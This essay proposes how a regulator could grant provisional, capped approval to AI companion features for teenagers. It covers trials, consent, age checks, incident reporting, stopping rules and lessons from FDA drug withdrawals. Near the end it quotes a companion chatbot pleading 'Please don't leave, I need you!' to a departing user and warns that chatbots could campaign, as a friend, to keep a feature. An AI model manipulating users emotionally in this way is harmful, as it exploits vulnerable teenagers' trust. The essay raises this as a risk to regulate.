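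Dropout matters most when the feature causes it. If the memory feature made 20% of its group 0.3 standard deviations worse off and those participants left the study, the analysis would miss 0.06 standard deviations of average harm, more than half the margin. Researchers should contact participants by phone or email instead of through the chatbot, pay for completed questionnaires, and keep following teenagers who stop using the product. They should also report how badly the missing participants would have to be doing to reverse the result.

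Novelty can make a new feature look better or worse than it will later. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests this, since the appeal of its warmer chatbots faded. The main measurement should therefore come at 12 months, with earlier measurements at one, three and six months to show the trend. A full year also covers exams and the summer holiday. Both groups go through these at the same time, so they cannot explain a difference between the groups.

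### Which harms a trial can settle

A trial of 6,500 teenagers can determine whether an AI companion's memory feature causes a modest average change in loneliness, depression, sleep or time with peers within a year. It can also detect a rise of about three percentage points in self-reported self-harm.

A trial with 3,250 teenagers in each group is too small to reliably detect increases in the rarer harms. At a rate of 0.5% a year, a group would have about 16 serious events, and at 0.75% it would have about 24, a difference that chance alone could easily produce. Five companies running the same protocol would together have 16,250 teenagers in each group, just enough to detect that rise if researchers could trace events through health records even for those who dropped out. The regulator should therefore require every company's trial to use the same outcomes and event definitions and to get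 permission to link health records.

Detecting a doubling of suicides would take nearly half a million participants, more than even pooled trials would have. The UK government study draws a similar conclusion about small trials and cohorts, and suggests a national reporting system for serious online harms. Such a system would be needed alongside the trial. Effects that take longer than a year to appear, such as a 13-year-old's later ability to make friends, would need a cohort that follows the participants into adulthood, although researchers would still know from the lottery who had the memory feature first.

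### Consent, assent and the American rules

American rules on research with children apply to most federally funded studies, and the FDA applies similar rules to the products it regulates. An institutional review board (an ethics board) sorts each study by risk. Minimal risk is no greater than the risk children face in daily life or routine examinations. A study with greater risk must offer a prospect of direct benefit to the child that justifies the risk. Without that prospect, the board can approve only a minor increase over minimal risk, and only in research on a disorder or condition the child has. Any other study needs a federal official's approval.

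The board should treat the trial as carrying more than minimal risk with a prospect of direct benefit. A company might argue that memory is a minimal risk because most teenagers already use chatbots, but wide use does not show that a product is safe, and the trial is meant to find out whether it is. A board could hardly approve the trial without a prospective benefit, which is another reason to make companies name one before release.

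These rules would not cover a company that paid for its own study of an entertainment chatbot, because no federal money is involved and the FDA does not regulate the product. The statute that creates the provisional scheme would have to extend them to these studies.

For a study with a prospect of direct benefit, one parent's permission can be enough. The child must also assent, which means actively agreeing rather than just not objecting. The Bradford trial informs parents and lets them opt their child out, then each pupil chooses whether to join. Wood, Goodyear and colleagues (2023) used a similar approach in *Smartphones, social Media and Adolescent mental well-being*, a study of school phone rules. An opt-out produces a more representative sample, but it is too weak a form of permission for a trial that switches on an unproven feature. A trial with active permission would enrol a larger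 share of families who are comfortable with AI, and researchers should report how these families differ from those who refuse.

Participants should be able to leave the study without losing access to the chatbot, and those who turn 18 should consent again as adults. Parents should not see their child's conversations unless there is an immediate danger to life, and researchers must explain this exception before a child agrees to take part. The research team should also get a federal certificate of confidentiality, which protects sensitive research records from most court demands.

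### Whether it is ethical to randomise

Randomising would be hard to defend if researchers gave an untested product to children who did not want it. According to the UK government study, an ethics committee would be unlikely to approve giving young children phones to study the effects. The protocol avoids this problem by enrolling only teenagers who already use the chatbot and have asked for memory, and using a lottery to decide which of them wait for it.

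Some teenagers in the comparison group might miss a real benefit, but nobody knows whether that benefit exists, and they keep the same chatbot in the meantime. The memory feature may harm other participants, but under provisional release a similar number of teenagers would have it anyway, so random assignment adds no exposure and lets researchers learn from it. An expert at Wellcome, the foundation that funds the Bradford trial, writes that decisions about a child's life online already feel "like an experiment" whose answers will take time.

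Deciding whether to admit teenagers with recent suicidal thoughts is harder. Excluding them would protect them during the trial, but they would later use the feature with no evidence of how it affects them. The Bradford trial has no specific exclusion criteria, and its researchers are especially interested in pupils with existing anxiety. A companion trial carries more risk because it adds a feature instead of limiting one. It should admit these teenagers only after the first few hundred participants have safely completed three months, and only if each teenager has a named clinician.

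### Who runs the trial and who sees the data

The company has to turn memory on and off, because no one else can, but it should have no other role in running the study. An independent team should draw the lottery, collect the questionnaires and analyse the results. The company would pay into a fund controlled by the regulator, which would choose the team, so that the researchers' next contract would not depend on pleasing the company.

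The cost of a follow-up study is small for a large company. A randomised trial in this field would cost £2 million to £4 million, according to the UK government study, and the Wellcome grant for the Bradford trial is £1.2 million, according to Born in Bradford's *The IRL trial*. Charities also pay for independent research. The Huo Family Foundation (2026) awarded $17.6 million to 20 projects on young people and digital technology, including chatbots, but that could not pay for a large trial of every companion feature.

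The team should register the protocol, including the main outcomes, the margin and the analysis plan, before enrolling anyone. Bradford's researchers registered theirs on 9 July 2026, two months before the first planned enrolment. The registry entry gives a limit of one hour of social media a day, while the project's website gives two. Plans often change after a feasibility study, but the registry should list each change with its date so that readers can tell which changes came before the results.

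Data access needs legal backing. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, finds little causal evidence linking design features to emotional harm and says there is no independent, verifiable safety testing of commercial chatbots. It recommends that legislators mandate transparency. Without a mandate, companies can cut off researchers' access at any time. The UK government study describes earlier projects that ran into trouble when companies refused to give them data.

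Researchers can ask users to donate their records, as Yu and colleagues did when 11 young people gave them 253 Character.AI conversations, with parental consent for the minors. Donation works for small studies but is limited to what the company's download tool provides. The statute should therefore require the company to deliver usage logs for every participant, along with the exact version of the chatbot each one used.

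The logs should go to a secure research facility, and other researchers should be able to apply to check the analysis, as they can with Bradford's data. Conversations are more sensitive than usage times. McKay reports that Thomas Maddox, a member of the FDA's advisory committee, argued that conversations with mental health chatbots should stay with the medical community or researchers, because technology companies have different incentives. The company already holds its users' chats, so a companion trial would bar it from linking them to participants' questionnaires. Automated tools could count warning signs across all the conversations, and trained staff could read a small sample with the participants' permission.

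### When the model changes during the trial

A company will probably update its chatbot several times during a year-long trial. Kim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to write their transcripts in April 2025, and OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to a newer model by the time their paper appeared in December. Their finding still applies fairly well because they tested a style of conversation that any model can produce. A trial that describes what a feature does will stay useful for longer than one that defines the feature by a version number.

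It is better to let the chatbot change during the trial and give both groups every update on the same day. Memory then remains the only difference between the groups, and the trial measures its average effect across the versions in use. Freezing the chatbot for the whole trial would also give a clean comparison, but participants would spend a year with an ageing model, and the result would describe a product that nobody else still used. A study that compared the same teenagers before and after release could not separate the effect of memory from the effects of later updates.

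A memory feature might do more harm in one version of a chatbot than in another. A version that professes affection may foster more dependence than a reserved one with the same memory of a child's troubles. If memory's effect differs between two versions by as much as its average effect, detecting that difference takes about four times as many participants as detecting the average effect. A trial cannot test every update at that scale, so the regulator needs rules for deciding which changes require new evidence.

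| Change | Examples | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on conversation | Security patch, faster servers, new layout | Record it |
| Same function, different behaviour | New underlying model, new instructions on tone, longer memory | Repeat the crisis tests and compare behaviour with the approved version |
| Behaviour outside the tested range | A model clearly warmer than any version in the trial | Run a bridging trial before wider release |
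| New function or new users | Voice, a romantic persona, unprompted messages, children under 13 | Apply again, with a new study |
| Urgent safety fix | Blocking replies that encourage self-harm | Release at once, then test within 30 days |

An outside tester would compare behaviour by running the same scripted conversations on both versions. Raters who did not know which version they were reading would score warmth, flattery, use of personal details and how often the chatbot encouraged the user to see other people. Kirk and colleagues adjusted warmth by measured amounts, so a regulator could treat it somewhat like a dose. If the new version scores within the range that trial participants have used, the existing evidence still applies.

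A bridging trial is a short study used to apply evidence about an approved version to a new one. Over four weeks, it would compare loneliness and dependence among teenagers using the two versions, both with memory on. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, it needs about 390 teenagers per group. The company could recruit them from the main trial by giving a random share of each group the update a month early. A month is too short to detect lasting harm, so the trial can show only that the new version has similar early effects.

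The follow-up study should compare each new version with the version the regulator approved rather than the previous version. Ten updates that each raised warmth by two points on a 100-point scale would look trivial one at a time, but together they would add 20 points.

Companies would also be tempted to classify a major change as minor. California's SB 1119 lets them decide, but under conditional approval the independent team should see every change before release and be able to ask the regulator to reclassify it. To limit the paperwork, the regulator could borrow from device law. The 2022 act that reformed accelerated approval also lets device makers agree with the FDA on future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. A chatbot company could similarly list the updates it expects over the year and the tests each must pass, and would need to apply again only for changes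 outside the plan.

The company's own experiments could also distort the trial's results. Companies often show different versions of a product to different users to see which keeps them using it longer. During the trial, the company should either leave participants out of these experiments or assign each version to the same proportion of participants in both trial groups, and it should record each experiment in the logs.

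A company with several features to study could use a platform trial, which lets researchers add new groups under an existing protocol and ethical approval. Memory, a persona and unprompted messages could share one comparison group with all three switched off, so the company would need four groups instead of six. The UK government study reported in 2025 that funders were considering the infrastructure for platform trials in mental health but had not yet established any. Until that infrastructure exists, a company's second feature would need a separate trial with its own comparison group.

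## Limiting exposure and watching for harm while the study runs

A follow-up study protects its participants better than it protects anyone else. A large trial normally has a data and safety monitoring board, a small panel of independent clinicians and statisticians who see the results for each trial group while the trial runs and can recommend stopping it. Under provisional release, most teenagers using the feature would be outside the trial, and no board would monitor what happened to them.

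Suppose a chatbot's memory causes one extra serious event, such as a hospital visit for self-harm, per 10,000 users a year, and the study and the decision on it take three years. That would mean 300 extra events among a million users, but six among 20,000. The trial's 3,250 teenagers with memory would have about a third of one extra event in their year, so its board would almost certainly see nothing wrong. A cap on users limits this harm even if nobody detects it.

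### A cap on users

A cap of 20,000 users per product would not limit total exposure, because there are too many products. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 337 active companion apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. If each app had 20,000 users, 6.7 million people could have the feature. The regulator should set a total for each type of feature and divide it among the applicants whose studies are ready to start.

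Caps on the number of users suit new features. If millions of teenagers already use a feature, a cap would take it away from most of them, and some will be distressed to lose it. A regulator could close the feature to new users immediately, then switch it off for existing users in stages, choosing the order by lottery and giving several weeks' notice.

### Release by stages

Utah's pilot of AI-issued acne prescriptions loosens oversight as evidence accumulates. It runs for a year from 5 October 2026. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, Nolla Health's AI system issues prescriptions without prior approval, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The pilot takes only adults and offers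 only topical treatments, although the company's medical adviser told KSL in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that he hopes to extend it to patients from age 13.

An older Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's AI system renews existing prescriptions, has larger stages. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The company must show consistent safety in each stage before the next one opens. After about three months, the pilot was still in its first stage and no serious incidents had been reported, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page.

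These stages can expose common errors. If no serious error occurs among 100 patients, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, or about 0.24% if none occurs among 1,250.

A companion feature could not copy the first stage exactly, because a chatbot cannot hold every reply until a clinician approves it. Staff could instead read every conversation on the day it happened. If 500 teenagers had one conversation a day, and each conversation took five minutes to read, staff would need about 42 hours a day, which is work for five or six people. With 20,000 teenagers it would take more than 200 people, so staff would have to read a sample. If one conversation in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a weekly random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including one. The study would therefore also need software that picks out conversations about self-harm, abuse or sex.

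| Stage | Teenagers with memory | Review | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, three months | 500 | Staff read every conversation the same day | No reply that encourages self-harm or secrecy; reviewers agree on what counts as a failure |
| 2, six months | 5,000 | Staff read flagged conversations within a day, plus a random sample | Failures below the limit set in advance; trial recruitment on schedule |
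| 3, until the decision | 20,000 | Weekly random sample, plus flagged conversations | Results of the follow-up study |

The numbers are illustrative. Teenagers would have to know that staff were reading their conversations, and some would confide less as a result, so results from the first stage would probably understate how often difficult subjects come up.

Utah also has a simpler test for moving to the next stage than a companion scheme would, because a physician either agrees with a prescription or does not. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations. Reviewers of a companion feature would have no comparable right answer for judging its reply to a 14-year-old who writes that nobody likes her.

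### Age checks

A cap on minors works only if the company knows who is a minor. Under SB 1119, a company must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. For apps, the operating system collects an age when someone sets up an account and passes on one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. The bracket is only as accurate as the age entered at setup. Eichen and Leong explain that, for websites, proposed state regulations would accept facial age estimation, government identification or cryptographic proof of age, but not a user's own declaration.

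Facial age estimation is weakest close to 18. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests, and the most relevant is its "Challenge 25" test. It measures how often software mistakes someone of about 17 for a person of 25 or over, who would need no further check. In the May 2025 results, the best algorithm made this mistake 1.7% of the time, plus or minus one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. In the first round a year earlier, the rates ranged from 4.7% to 35.3%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST ACCS*.

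Those rates depend on the seven-year buffer. Suppose an algorithm's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. With the cut-off at 18, a user who is exactly 17 would pass as an adult 37% of the time, and a 20-year-old would be taken for a child 25% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 25 reduces the 17-year-old's chance of passing to 0.4%, but 95% of 20-year-olds would then have to prove their age another way. The measured rate of 1.7% is higher than 0.4%, which suggests that real algorithms make more large errors than a bell curve predicts.

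Even if only 1.7% of 17-year-olds got the adult version, that would be 17,000 in every million, with memory on and nobody counting them. A company should look for these users afterwards, for instance by checking accounts that mention school timetables, and report how many it finds.

### Parental consent

SB 1119 relies on a parent's account linked to the child's. Without a linked account, nobody can change the protective settings. A teenager could open a second account and pose as the parent, so the age check has to cover that account too.

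Parents need to know that a provisional feature's benefit is unproven, when its approval ends and which signs of trouble to look for. Utah's contract for the acne pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids advertising that implies the state's endorsement and terms of service that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm caused by the AI system's outputs. Both clauses would suit a scheme for AI companions with little change.

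Parental consent protects some children less than others. A parent who is rarely at home may approve everything, and a child in conflict with a parent may not ask for permission.

### Default settings and time limits

From July 2027, SB 1119 will require companies that admit children to start them with these settings, which only a parent can change:

- no persistent memory of earlier conversations;
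- no push notifications;
- at most one hour in a single session;
- at most two hours a day across all the company's chatbots.

The law sets different memory rules for users aged 16 and 17, who may reopen stored conversations as long as the company does not use those conversations to build a lasting profile. A company may turn memory on by default for them if it has effective guardrails, such as controls that stop the chatbot from returning to topics the company considers risky. The company itself judges whether its guardrails are effective, at least until the first audit.

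The time limits allow much longer use than Kirk and colleagues tested. Adults in their trial talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes each weekday, so two hours is at least twelve times the longest session. The limit also applies to each company separately, so a teenager who reaches it can open a rival's app.

Nobody has shown that two hours is the right limit, but a provisional scheme could test it. The company could randomly give half the families a default of 30 minutes and the other half two hours, within both the memory and no-memory groups of the follow-up study. The study could then test both memory and time limits with the same participants, provided that the effect of memory doesn't depend much on the time limit. Earlier studies found that the heaviest users were the loneliest, but could not establish whether heavy use caused loneliness or loneliness caused heavy use. Randomised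 limits could help to determine this.

### What to report, how fast and to whom

The text of SB 1119 on GovBuddy does not require companies to report individual incidents to the state. When a company concludes that a child is about to attempt suicide or self-harm, it must alert the parent if their accounts are linked, offer a quick connection to a crisis helpline, or both. An earlier draft gave companies 12 hours to notify a linked parent after signs of substantial risk, according to a California Legislature analysis from June 2026. The final text requires notice "as soon as practicable". A company that learns of a death or serious self-harm linked to its chatbot must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. The attorney general must open a channel for consumer complaints by 2028.

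The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to send monthly reports with usage figures, complaints, a random sample of cases, and the rate at which physicians agreed with the AI system. The company must also report any adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware".

That condition is a serious weakness for a companion feature. A doctor who prescribes a drug may see the patient again, but a chatbot company learns of a suicide attempt only if the family tells it or the child returns and mentions it. If the company must report only what it knows, it also has a reason not to look. Even doctors report few of the side effects they see. A 2006 review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir pooled 37 studies of voluntary reporting for drugs and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions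 went unreported. At that rate, the 300 extra events among a million users would produce 18 reports over three years, and the six among 20,000 would probably produce none.

A law on AI companions should therefore require companies to report on the chatbot's behaviour, which they can observe directly. An illustrative schedule follows.

| Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| A user's death, suicide attempt or hospital visit for self-harm, once the company learns of it | 72 hours, with conversation records within 15 days | Regulator and monitoring board |
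| A reply that encourages self-harm or secrecy, or is sexual, whether or not the child came to harm | 7 days | Regulator and monitoring board |
| A credible, imminent threat of suicide | At once | Crisis line or parent, with monthly totals to the regulator |
| Complaints, heavy night-time use, minors found on adult accounts | Monthly | Regulator, with a public summary every quarter |

Sponsors of American drug trials similarly have 7 days to report unexpected deaths and life-threatening reactions that the drug may have caused, and 15 days to report other serious unexpected reactions it may have caused. The 72-hour limit is shorter because the company already has the conversation and doesn't need to wait for medical records. The second row would probably be the most useful, since dangerous replies are far more common than injuries and reporting them doesn't require guessing whether the AI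 caused an injury.

### Finding a rare harm among common ones

Self-harm is already common among teenagers, so you cannot tell from a list of incidents whether a chatbot has added to it. At a background rate of 0.5% a year, a million users would have 5,000 hospital visits for self-harm even if the feature had no effect. The extra risk in the opening example would add 100, or 2%. Chance alone moves the yearly total by about 70 in either direction, and the national rate can easily shift by more than 2% from one year to the next. By the formula used for the follow-up study, a randomised trial would need nearly 8 million teenagers in each group to detect the difference.

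Because suicide is rarer, the same extra risk would be noticeable in a count of deaths. If about one user in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, the extra risk would double the deaths among a million users, from 100 to 200. But a company cannot count these deaths from its own records.

The regulator should require everyone who applies for the feature, including those still waiting, to permit linking of their health and death records as a condition of access. It could then compare users with waiting applicants without relying on anyone to report harm. Admitting applicants in randomly chosen months would also help, because any harm the feature causes should rise as each new group gets access. Comparing the same teenagers before and after they get access is less reliable, since some will apply just when they are getting worse.

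Unlike drugs, chatbots leave a record of every exchange before an injury. For each serious event, investigators could select several users of the same age and sex who had no such event. Raters who do not know which users had the event could then score all the conversations for how often the chatbot returned to old distress. If it did so much more often in the injured group, that would be evidence against the memory feature. This evidence would be weaker than a randomised comparison, because distressed children raise distressing subjects more often, but the method can work with a few dozen cases.

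### Stopping rules

A stopping rule fixes in advance the result that will halt a release. Without one, people can look at the same facts and disagree about whether to stop. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. State officials refused because physicians were still reviewing every prescription renewal. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) claimed "absolute authority" to change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks, but gave no number that would settle the dispute.

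The threshold for halting a feature has to account for how often the board checks the data, because repeated checks make a chance bad result more likely. A board that tested five times at the usual 5% level would halt a harmless feature about 14% of the time.

In a study of 20,000 users, a background rate of 0.5% a year would mean 25 hospital visits for self-harm each quarter. A rule could stop new enrollment and require the monitoring board to meet within seven days if there are 40 or more visits in any quarter.

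| True effect of the feature | Expected visits per quarter | Chance of a halt in one quarter | Chance of a halt within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 1 extra per 10,000 users a year | 25.5 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Risk up by half | 37.5 | 36% | 84% |
| Risk doubled | 50 | 94% | Over 99% |

Over three years, the rule would halt a harmless feature about 4% of the time. It would usually catch a doubling of risk within three months but almost never the small extra risk in the opening example, so the cap has to stay in place even when monitoring is good. The rule also needs complete counts from health records. If only 6% of visits were reported, a doubled risk would produce three reports a quarter.

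Lonely teenagers may have a higher background rate of harm than other teenagers, so the expected number of cases should come from applicants on the waiting list in the same quarter. That list would have to be several times larger than the user group, or chance variation in its rate would cause false alarms.

Some events are serious enough that a single case should halt the feature. If the chatbot has used a remembered detail to encourage a child to self-harm, the company should switch memory off for everyone until it finds the cause. In less clear cases, the board could first stop enrolling new users and let existing users keep the feature while it reviews the records, because losing it abruptly can hurt them too. The board should oversee every teenager who has the feature, whether or not they are in the trial.

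### Agreeing on software changes in advance

The FDA already accepts predetermined change control plans for medical devices, and such plans could spare the regulator a full application for every chatbot update. According to TechInformed, a plan includes the changes the maker intends to make, the methods it will use to develop and test each one, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the original application.

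This works best when the change is narrow, such as retraining an X-ray-reading system on images from more hospitals. Replacing a chatbot's underlying language model can change its tone, humour and response to a crisis all at once, in ways the maker cannot list beforehand. The FDA's experience is of limited help because none of the more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices it had authorised by November 2025 used generative AI for a clinical purpose.

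A plan for a companion feature could still cover many model updates if it set limits on behaviour instead of describing the software. Besides the crisis tests and the comparison of warmth, it could require the company to release a new model to 1% of users for two weeks before releasing it to anyone else. Christian Espinosa, a device security consultant interviewed by TechInformed, recommends staged rollout, the ability to roll back, and repeat tests of known bad outputs.

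An app can roll back to an earlier model only if that model is still available. Small companion apps often rent their language models from larger companies, which retire old versions on their own schedule. Such an app would need a contract that keeps the approved version running, or its provisional approval could lapse when the supplier switches that version off.

### What caps cost

A cap on users can make a release too small to learn from. The follow-up study needs 3,250 teenagers with the memory feature, so a release to 600 people, the size of the first two stages of Utah's acne pilot, would be too small. Detecting a 50% increase in serious events would take about 19,500 teenagers in each group, and one group alone would nearly fill a cap of 20,000. Caution also delays evidence of benefit. Three months into the Doctronic pilot, Utah had no robust evidence of benefit because it had scheduled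 most outcome measures for later stages.

Companies may also decide that 20,000 users are not worth the effort. The acne service costs $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At that price, 20,000 subscribers would bring in about $1.2 million a year, and three years of income, before running costs, would roughly cover one trial. A large company could afford the loss but might prefer to leave memory off for minors. If every company did so, the scheme would work like New York's ban, and nobody would learn whether memory helps.

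Bernstein argues that when a company voluntarily makes its product safer, it loses users to competitors that do not. A capped company would likewise lose users to any app that ignored the law, so the cap has to apply to every product that offers the feature, including those from abroad.

A regulator could raise the cap when a company meets its study milestones, for example from 20,000 to 100,000 places once the trial has enrolled all its participants. Companies would then have a commercial reason to recruit quickly, which drug makers usually lack after approval. If the feature carries the extra risk in the opening example, the higher cap would lead to eight additional serious events a year.

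## Confirming, extending or withdrawing at the deadline

Drug makers rarely fight a withdrawal. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count only three formal appeals against an FDA proposal to end an accelerated approval, and in most other cases the maker gave up the approval when the agency asked. Those three appeals, and two cases in which the FDA never opened formal proceedings, are the best guide to what might happen if a companion feature did poorly in a study and the company wanted to keep it.

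### Three contested withdrawals

In 2008 the FDA approved the cancer drug Avastin for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth, without evidence that patients lived longer. Four later trials failed to confirm a benefit, and in late 2010 the agency proposed to withdraw that approval. The maker, Genentech, appealed, and breast cancer patients spoke in favour of the drug at a public hearing. The FDA completed the withdrawal in late 2011, 11 months after proposing it. Many of the people Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed said the pathway had worked as intended in this case.

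Withdrawing Makena, a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby, took 30 months. The FDA approved it in 2011 after a trial of 463 women in which 36.3% of those on the drug gave birth early, against 54.9% on placebo. The confirmatory trial of 1,708 women found almost no difference. *Prevention of Preterm Birth with Progesterone* reports that 11% of women on the drug gave birth early against 11.5% on placebo, and 5.6% of newborns had serious complications against 5.0%.

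Most of the 30 months went on procedure. Witten (2023) gives the dates in *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*. The FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing Makena in October 2020, and the maker asked for a hearing nine days later. The agency granted the request in August 2021, but after a year of disputes over documents and questions, the two sides did not argue the evidence in public until the hearing in October 2022. The outside advisers then voted 15–0 that the trial had not verified a benefit, which the maker, Covis, had already conceded. They voted 14–1 against leaving Makena on sale during another trial. FDA issued its final decision in April 2023, effective the same day.

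Covis argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, mostly outside the United States. The women did differ, largely because of the early approval. American women could already get Makena, so few wanted to risk a placebo, and researchers recruited 61% of participants in Russia and Ukraine and only 22% in the United States. A company could make the same argument about a companion feature if teenagers who could get it elsewhere stayed out of the trial.

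Covis then identified 87 of the 1,708 women (about 5%) who seemed to benefit on a new measure, and offered to sell Makena only to women like them while it ran another study. Witten, who presided over the hearing, considered the apparent benefit a hypothesis to test, not a reason to keep selling the drug. The committee's patient representative doubted that a new trial could recruit while the drug was on sale, saying that she would "find a way to get it" rather than leave her treatment to chance. Another member, the biostatistician Susan Ellenberg, said "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work" in response to the argument about unmet need.

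Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma (a blood cancer), was the first withdrawal under the 2022 reform. The FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) describes a confirmatory trial of 495 patients that missed its main goal of delaying the disease's progression. Median survival was about five months shorter with Pepaxto than with the comparison drug, although the range of plausible effects included no difference. The maker, Oncopeptides, reclassified 29 patients in the comparison group and announced that Pepaxto delayed progression by 1.9 months. The FDA rejected the reanalysis because it departed from the agreed plan.

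Tobolowsky and Butler (2024), in *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval*, count 231 days from proposal to decision. Peter Marks, who made the decision, had no part in the proposal, as the new law requires. Pink Sheet's *New Accelerated Approval Withdrawal Process More Streamlined, Marks Says* quotes him as saying that everyone "knew what needed to happen at the right times".

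The seven months make the new procedure look better than it is. Oncopeptides had sent the FDA its first results in May 2021, ten weeks after approval. It asked to withdraw the drug that October, which led the agency to cancel a meeting of its advisers, and then took the request back in January 2022. The final decision came 33 months after the first bad result. By then Pepaxto was no longer on sale in the United States, according to AHA's *FDA withdraws accelerated approval of myeloma drug*, so neither the company nor patients had much to lose from its withdrawal. A statute for companion features should make a company's request to withdraw irrevocable, or at least keep the regulator's timetable running after such a request.

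### Ocaliva and Elevidys

The FDA gave Ocaliva accelerated approval in 2016 for primary biliary cholangitis, a disease that destroys the bile ducts in the liver. In 2024 the confirmatory trial showed no reduction in deaths, liver transplants or other serious outcomes. The maker, Intercept, pointed to a comparison with medical records in which untreated patients had done worse than those on the drug. Some patients taking Ocaliva had also suffered serious liver injuries. The FDA's advisers voted that the data did not support full approval, and the agency refused to grant it but let sales continue while it considered more data. In 2025 the FDA found further safety problems and asked Intercept to withdraw the drug, and Intercept did.

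This happened because there was no rule for a doubtful result. The FDA had refused to confirm the drug's approval but had not proposed withdrawing it, and patients kept taking the drug until the evidence of harm grew. Some of them may have benefited, and Kaltenboeck and colleagues leave open whether the drug should have stayed available in the meantime. But neither side had to settle the question by a set date.

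Families' wishes affected the outcome twice for Elevidys, the gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. In the confirmatory trial, treated boys improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that chance could explain. Some secondary measures, such as the time a boy took to stand up, looked better, though the trial was not designed to test them. Parents argued that those gains mattered to them. The FDA granted full approval for boys who could still walk, and extended accelerated approval to those who could not.

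After patients died of liver failure in 2025, the FDA demanded that the maker, Sarepta, stop shipping the product, but did not use its withdrawal procedure. Parents who had been given no say campaigned to have it back, and the agency soon allowed treatment to resume for boys who could walk. Kaltenboeck and colleagues conclude that even urgent enforcement should give the people affected a chance to speak. A regulator of AI companions would face the same problem if it switched off a feature that thousands of teenagers liked.

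A company with a chatbot can also reach those teenagers directly. In March 2024 TikTok showed American users a message urging them to call Congress about a bill that threatened to ban the app, and some of the callers were children. A companion could make a similar appeal as if it were the user's friend. Bernstein's brief quotes a companion that replied, when a user tried to leave, "Please don't leave, I need you!" The law should bar companies from using the feature to campaign to keep it available.

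### What doctors did after a failed trial

Prescribing usually falls before the regulator acts. In *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023) followed 4,342 patients with one of five types of cancer for which the FDA had granted an accelerated approval that later ended. Before the negative trial was published, the drug accounted for 35.5% of the treatments that eligible patients started, compared with 15.7% between publication and withdrawal.

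The fall was uneven. In stomach cancer the share fell from 71.4% to 38.6%, and the approval lasted three years after the bad result. Better treatments may have arrived in the meantime, so the failed trials may not explain the whole decline.

A second study, by Catherine Hwang and colleagues, covered four uses of cancer drugs among commercially insured patients. Craven (2025), in *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval*, reports that use dropped after the negative results but in some cases never reached zero. Formal withdrawal of approval came one to 47 months after those results. Doctors could still prescribe the drugs because they remained on sale for other cancers.

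Makena's use fell by 45% between the publication of the failed trial and the hearing, according to its maker. Sales of idelalisib, a drug for slow-growing lymphomas, fell from $168 million in 2016 to $62 million in 2021 as reports of extra deaths accumulated. *Clinical Trials Portfolio and Regulatory History of Idelalisib in Indolent Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma* adds that the required trial had enrolled only 96 people when the maker gave up the approvals for these lymphomas in 2022, more than seven years after receiving them.

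Even with doctors reading the trial results, about half the use continued. Teenagers don't need a prescription to open a companion app, and few parents follow the research on chatbots. Publishing a negative result would probably change very little, so the regulator's decision has to limit use, as doctors partly do for drugs.

### Expiry dates in Europe and Japan

American accelerated approvals have no expiry date, so Exondys 51, Sarepta's first muscular dystrophy drug, is still on sale ten years after its approval, although the company did not produce confirmatory data within the agreed time. In trials of two sister drugs, reported in November 2025, boys who took the drugs for 96 weeks climbed stairs no better than boys on placebo, and Sarepta still plans to seek full approval. Tibau and colleagues found that nine of 31 withdrawals of cancer approvals happened because nobody had produced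 confirmatory data. Among the withdrawn cancer approvals that Du and colleagues examined, the average time on the market was 5.0 years and the longest was 10.1.

In Europe, an expiry date did not bring a quick end to the authorisation of Translarna, another treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The EU granted the drug a conditional authorisation in 2014 and renewed it year after year, although its later placebo-controlled trials missed their main goals. In September 2023 the European Medicines Agency's expert committee recommended against another renewal, and it confirmed that view in January 2024 after the maker, PTC Therapeutics, asked it to reconsider. Families and patient groups objected. The European Commission, which makes the final decision, sent the question back to the committee, which again recommended against renewal in June and October 2024. The Commission ended the authorisation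 in March 2025, though some countries could still arrange supply for existing patients.

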